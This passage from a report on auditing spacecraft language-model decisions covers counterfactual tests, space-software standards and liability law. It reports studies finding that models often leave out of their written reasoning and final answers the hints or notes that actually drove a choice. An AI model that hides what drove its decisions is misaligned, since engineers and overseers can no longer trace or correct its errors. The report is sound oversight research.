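Engineers can find out what a decision depended on by changing one input and running the model again. This is a counterfactual test. Suppose the satellite's model wrote "panel B is dead" in its notes and later turned down a heater to save power. Engineers might get results like these, which are invented:

| Change to the input | Model's choice |
|---|---|
| None | Turn down the heater |
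| Remove the flight rule about the camera | Turn down the heater |
| Raise panel B's reading from 0.2 to 3 watts | Turn down the heater |
| Remove the note "panel B is dead" | Try the backup regulator |

The note would be the main reason for the choice. The test would also show that the model kept its old diagnosis even when panel B was clearly producing power.

Such tests can miss a cause when two inputs support the same choice. If a retrieved report also listed panel B as failed, removing only the note might not change the choice, so engineers would have to remove both. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs to test in addition to the 20 single inputs.

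Changing one reading can also produce telemetry that no real satellite would send. If panel B's output rises but the battery charge stays the same, the model may react to the inconsistency. A digital twin can calculate readings that are consistent with each other. If the model's answers vary at random, engineers have to run each version of the telemetry several times.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran counterfactual tests on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Five kinds of written hint changed the answer in this way in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, about 34%. Some of these changes may have been random, because Young ran each version of a question only once.

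In some runs, the model was given a hint that it had chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation, although it had never given that answer. The hint, which resembles a note from an earlier decision on a spacecraft, changed the model's answer in 650 of 5,976 runs (11%).

### Whether written reasoning shows why a model acted

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a reliable explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. Engineers who read it instead of running hundreds of counterfactual tests would be relying on that faithfulness.

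Young checked this by looking at the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and counting how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Two methods gave different results:

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by key phrases and three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
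| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while the other method first accepted any of several key phrases. A model that mentions an expert's opinion but then gives another reason for its answer can pass the phrase check and fail Claude Sonnet 4's.

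By Claude's judgement, the hint about an earlier answer was acknowledged least often. At that rate, if 100 decisions during an outage depended on the model's own notes, engineers would find no acknowledgement of the notes in about 65 of them. The real number could be much higher or lower, because a quiz is very different from a spacecraft fault, but relying on the model's reasoning to reveal a mistake that began in the notes would be risky.

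The rate also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models small enough for a spacecraft accelerator, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, scored 56.9% and 60.9%, and a model with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3%.

Results for the same model can also differ between studies. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, while Young's own figure was 74.8%. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that its judge was more generous, and that the company hosting the model may have updated it. Engineers would therefore have to measure the rate for the exact model they fly, with hints that resemble its real inputs.

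They would also need to save all of the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one answer, not a list of influences. Either way, saving only the answer would leave out most of the evidence.

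*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, and that searching for words can mislead. The researchers studied three models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. The argument is reasonable, since a short explanation always leaves something out. But an omission can matter in an audit even if everything in the reasoning is true, because engineers can't correct an old note if they don't learn that it influenced a decision.

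Auditors can also insert errors into the model's reasoning and check whether they affect what it writes next, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that step. The paper finds that the role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task, so results from easy faults may not apply to hard ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes measuring whether a step is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient, using only the model's inputs and outputs.

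With access to the weights, engineers can also examine the model's internal values. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies cases in which a model settles on an answer before writing the reasoning that justifies it. The researchers found a pattern in the internal values that predicted the answer. Pushing the values along this pattern changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Replaying the decision on Earth reproduces the internal values, so the spacecraft doesn't have to store or send them.

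Written reasoning is still useful as a source of ideas to test. If a flight rule appears in it as the reason the model didn't switch regulators, engineers can remove the rule and run the model again. If the model still doesn't switch, the rule probably wasn't the real reason, or wasn't the only one.

### Which standards an audit could apply

Auditors also need a standard for judging how the team built and tested the system. NASA (2022) sets binding requirements in a document called NPR 7150.2D, which expires in March 2027. They apply to JPL as far as its contract specifies. For software that is critical to safety or to the mission, the requirements include the following:

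- The software detects accidental changes to its memory and recovers to a known safe state.
- It checks the integrity of its inputs and outputs.
- It responds to a problem in time to prevent a hazardous event.
- No single software event or action can start an identified hazard.

An onboard model could meet some of these requirements with help from other software. Checksums and error-correcting memory can detect changed weights, and an independent monitor can keep a single wrong answer from causing a hazard.

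The testing requirement is much harder to apply to a language model. Tests of safety-critical software have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a rule turns off the camera when the battery is low and the camera is on, engineers test it with both conditions true, and then with each one false in turn. But a language model's decisions come from billions of weights, not from written conditions. Engineers could test every line of the code that multiplies those weights and still learn little about which faults the model will misdiagnose.

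Under the requirements, engineers must also verify software obtained elsewhere, such as a downloaded component, to the same level as software they developed themselves. A separate NASA standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, covers software assurance and determines which components count as safety-critical. The agency's online software handbook brings the two documents together with guidance and lessons from past projects (NASA, 2026).

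NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in that handbook, covers language models, retrieval and systems that act on their own. It states that AI must still meet all the requirements in NPR 7150.2. It recommends that projects track every version of their models, prompts, retrieval settings and safety filters, and be able to reproduce a model. Projects should also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough under stated conditions.

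This guidance recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical roles unless the appropriate authority approves the safety case. It also warns that "no provable means yet exists" to certify AI for such roles, and says projects must keep human oversight. During an outage, nobody can oversee a decision as the AI makes it. A mission team would have to argue that setting limits beforehand and auditing decisions afterwards is enough. The guidance doesn't explicitly accept or reject that argument.

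European missions have less specific guidance on language models. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) explains how to select data, train and test models, and run them inside a "safety cage", which is similar to runtime assurance. It focuses on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. Its stated scope doesn't mention generative models. Some of the advice still applies to them, but a team that downloads a language model usually can't inspect the data its developer trained it on.

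The handbook supports the ECSS standards but isn't a standard itself. ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report* explains that the older standards fit machine learning poorly because developers repeatedly train, test and adjust a model, while the standards assume a different way of developing software. The study calls for evidence about the data, the trained model and the version that finally runs on the hardware. Evidence about the final version matters for a language model because quantization changes the model after training.

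ECSS (2025) lists a formal standard on machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation, apparently as a new document in preparation. ESA also has a project meant to help extend the handbook. It covers telemetry anomalies, camera-based navigation and Earth observation, but not models that write plans or commands.

Japan's guidance focuses on deep learning for recognizing objects and terrain. In JAXA's *2024年度 宇宙航空安全・ミッション保証シンポジウム* (2025), the report of a symposium on safety and mission assurance, JAXA researchers describe a handbook that already recommends a kind of audit: monitoring the system in flight, saving data when something unexpected happens and analysing it afterwards. Engineers can use an image that highlights what influenced the result. In one example, a network labelled a picture "ship" because it had recognized the pier.

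Saving only unexpected cases could leave out the most dangerous errors. According to the handbook, a network can be confident and wrong. If low confidence triggers the recording, such an error may leave no record. For text records, the storage saved doesn't justify the risk, since 1,400 of them take up only 28 MB.

JAXA plans to add AI to its software development standards and expects generative AI to create further problems for quality assurance. The learned software it has already flown is much easier to audit. Its SLIM lander, which reached the Moon in January 2024, used a formula fitted to data to correct its engine start time. Engineers can recalculate that correction from the recorded inputs and see how each term contributed, which they can't do with a language model.

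| Document | Status | Covers generative models? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's software requirements | Binding on NASA projects, with approved exceptions | Yes, as software, but the tests suit written code |
| NASA's AI guidance | Recommended | Yes, by name |
| ECSS machine-learning handbook | Supporting guidance | Not named in its scope |
| JAXA's AI handbook | Guidance | No, it focuses on recognition |

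None of the four fully specifies what to record about each decision a language model makes during an outage. NASA's guidance comes closest, but it mostly covers the versions of a system's parts. A mission would have to add its own requirements for recording the inputs, output, monitor verdicts and effect of each decision.

### Who answers for a decision

A model can't be held legally responsible for what it does. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The United States is directly responsible for NASA spacecraft.

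The Outer Space Treaty requires states to provide continuing supervision of companies' space activities, but it doesn't say that supervision has to be live. Spacecraft have always had periods without contact, so an outage alone seems unlikely to violate this duty. A state could supervise by approving the model's authority in advance, requiring limits on that authority and a way to end it, and checking the records later. It would have a weaker case if it let a company fly a model with no limits and no records. No court has decided how much supervision an onboard language model needs.

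The Liability Convention of 1972 determines when a launching state has to pay for damage. A launching state is one that launches an object or arranges its launch, or one whose territory or facilities are used for the launch. More than one state can be liable for the same satellite, for instance if a company from one country launches from another.

| Where the damage occurs | When the launching state is liable |
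|---|---|
| On Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight | Regardless of fault |
| To another state's spacecraft elsewhere | If the state, or people it is responsible for, were at fault |

Suppose a model fires a satellite's thrusters during an outage and the satellite hits one from another country. The injured state would have to show that people were at fault, because software can't be at fault under the convention. It might argue that engineers gave an untested model control of the thrusters or ignored the model's earlier mistakes. If debris from the same satellite damaged a house, the injured state wouldn't have to prove fault, and the cause of the model's decision would matter much less.

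The convention doesn't define fault, and countries have rarely tested what the term means. When an American communications satellite and a defunct Russian one collided in 2009, neither country made a formal claim under the convention. Standards such as NASA's could help show what careful engineers would have done, but following them wouldn't automatically clear a country of fault.

Decision records could help either side in such a dispute. They might show that the operators set sensible limits and a sensor failed without warning, or that the monitor rejected similar commands for days before the outage and nobody investigated. An operator that controls the only copy could change it, so a regulator or other independent body should receive the latest hash at each contact. States normally have a year to make a claim, counted from the damage or from when they identify the state responsible. Operators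 should keep the records at least until any claim is settled.

The convention doesn't cover damage to a launching state's own nationals or compensate a state for losing its own spacecraft. If a model drained the battery of a NASA rover, NASA would bear the loss and investigate it. Whether the model's developer owed anything would depend on its contract with NASA and on national law.
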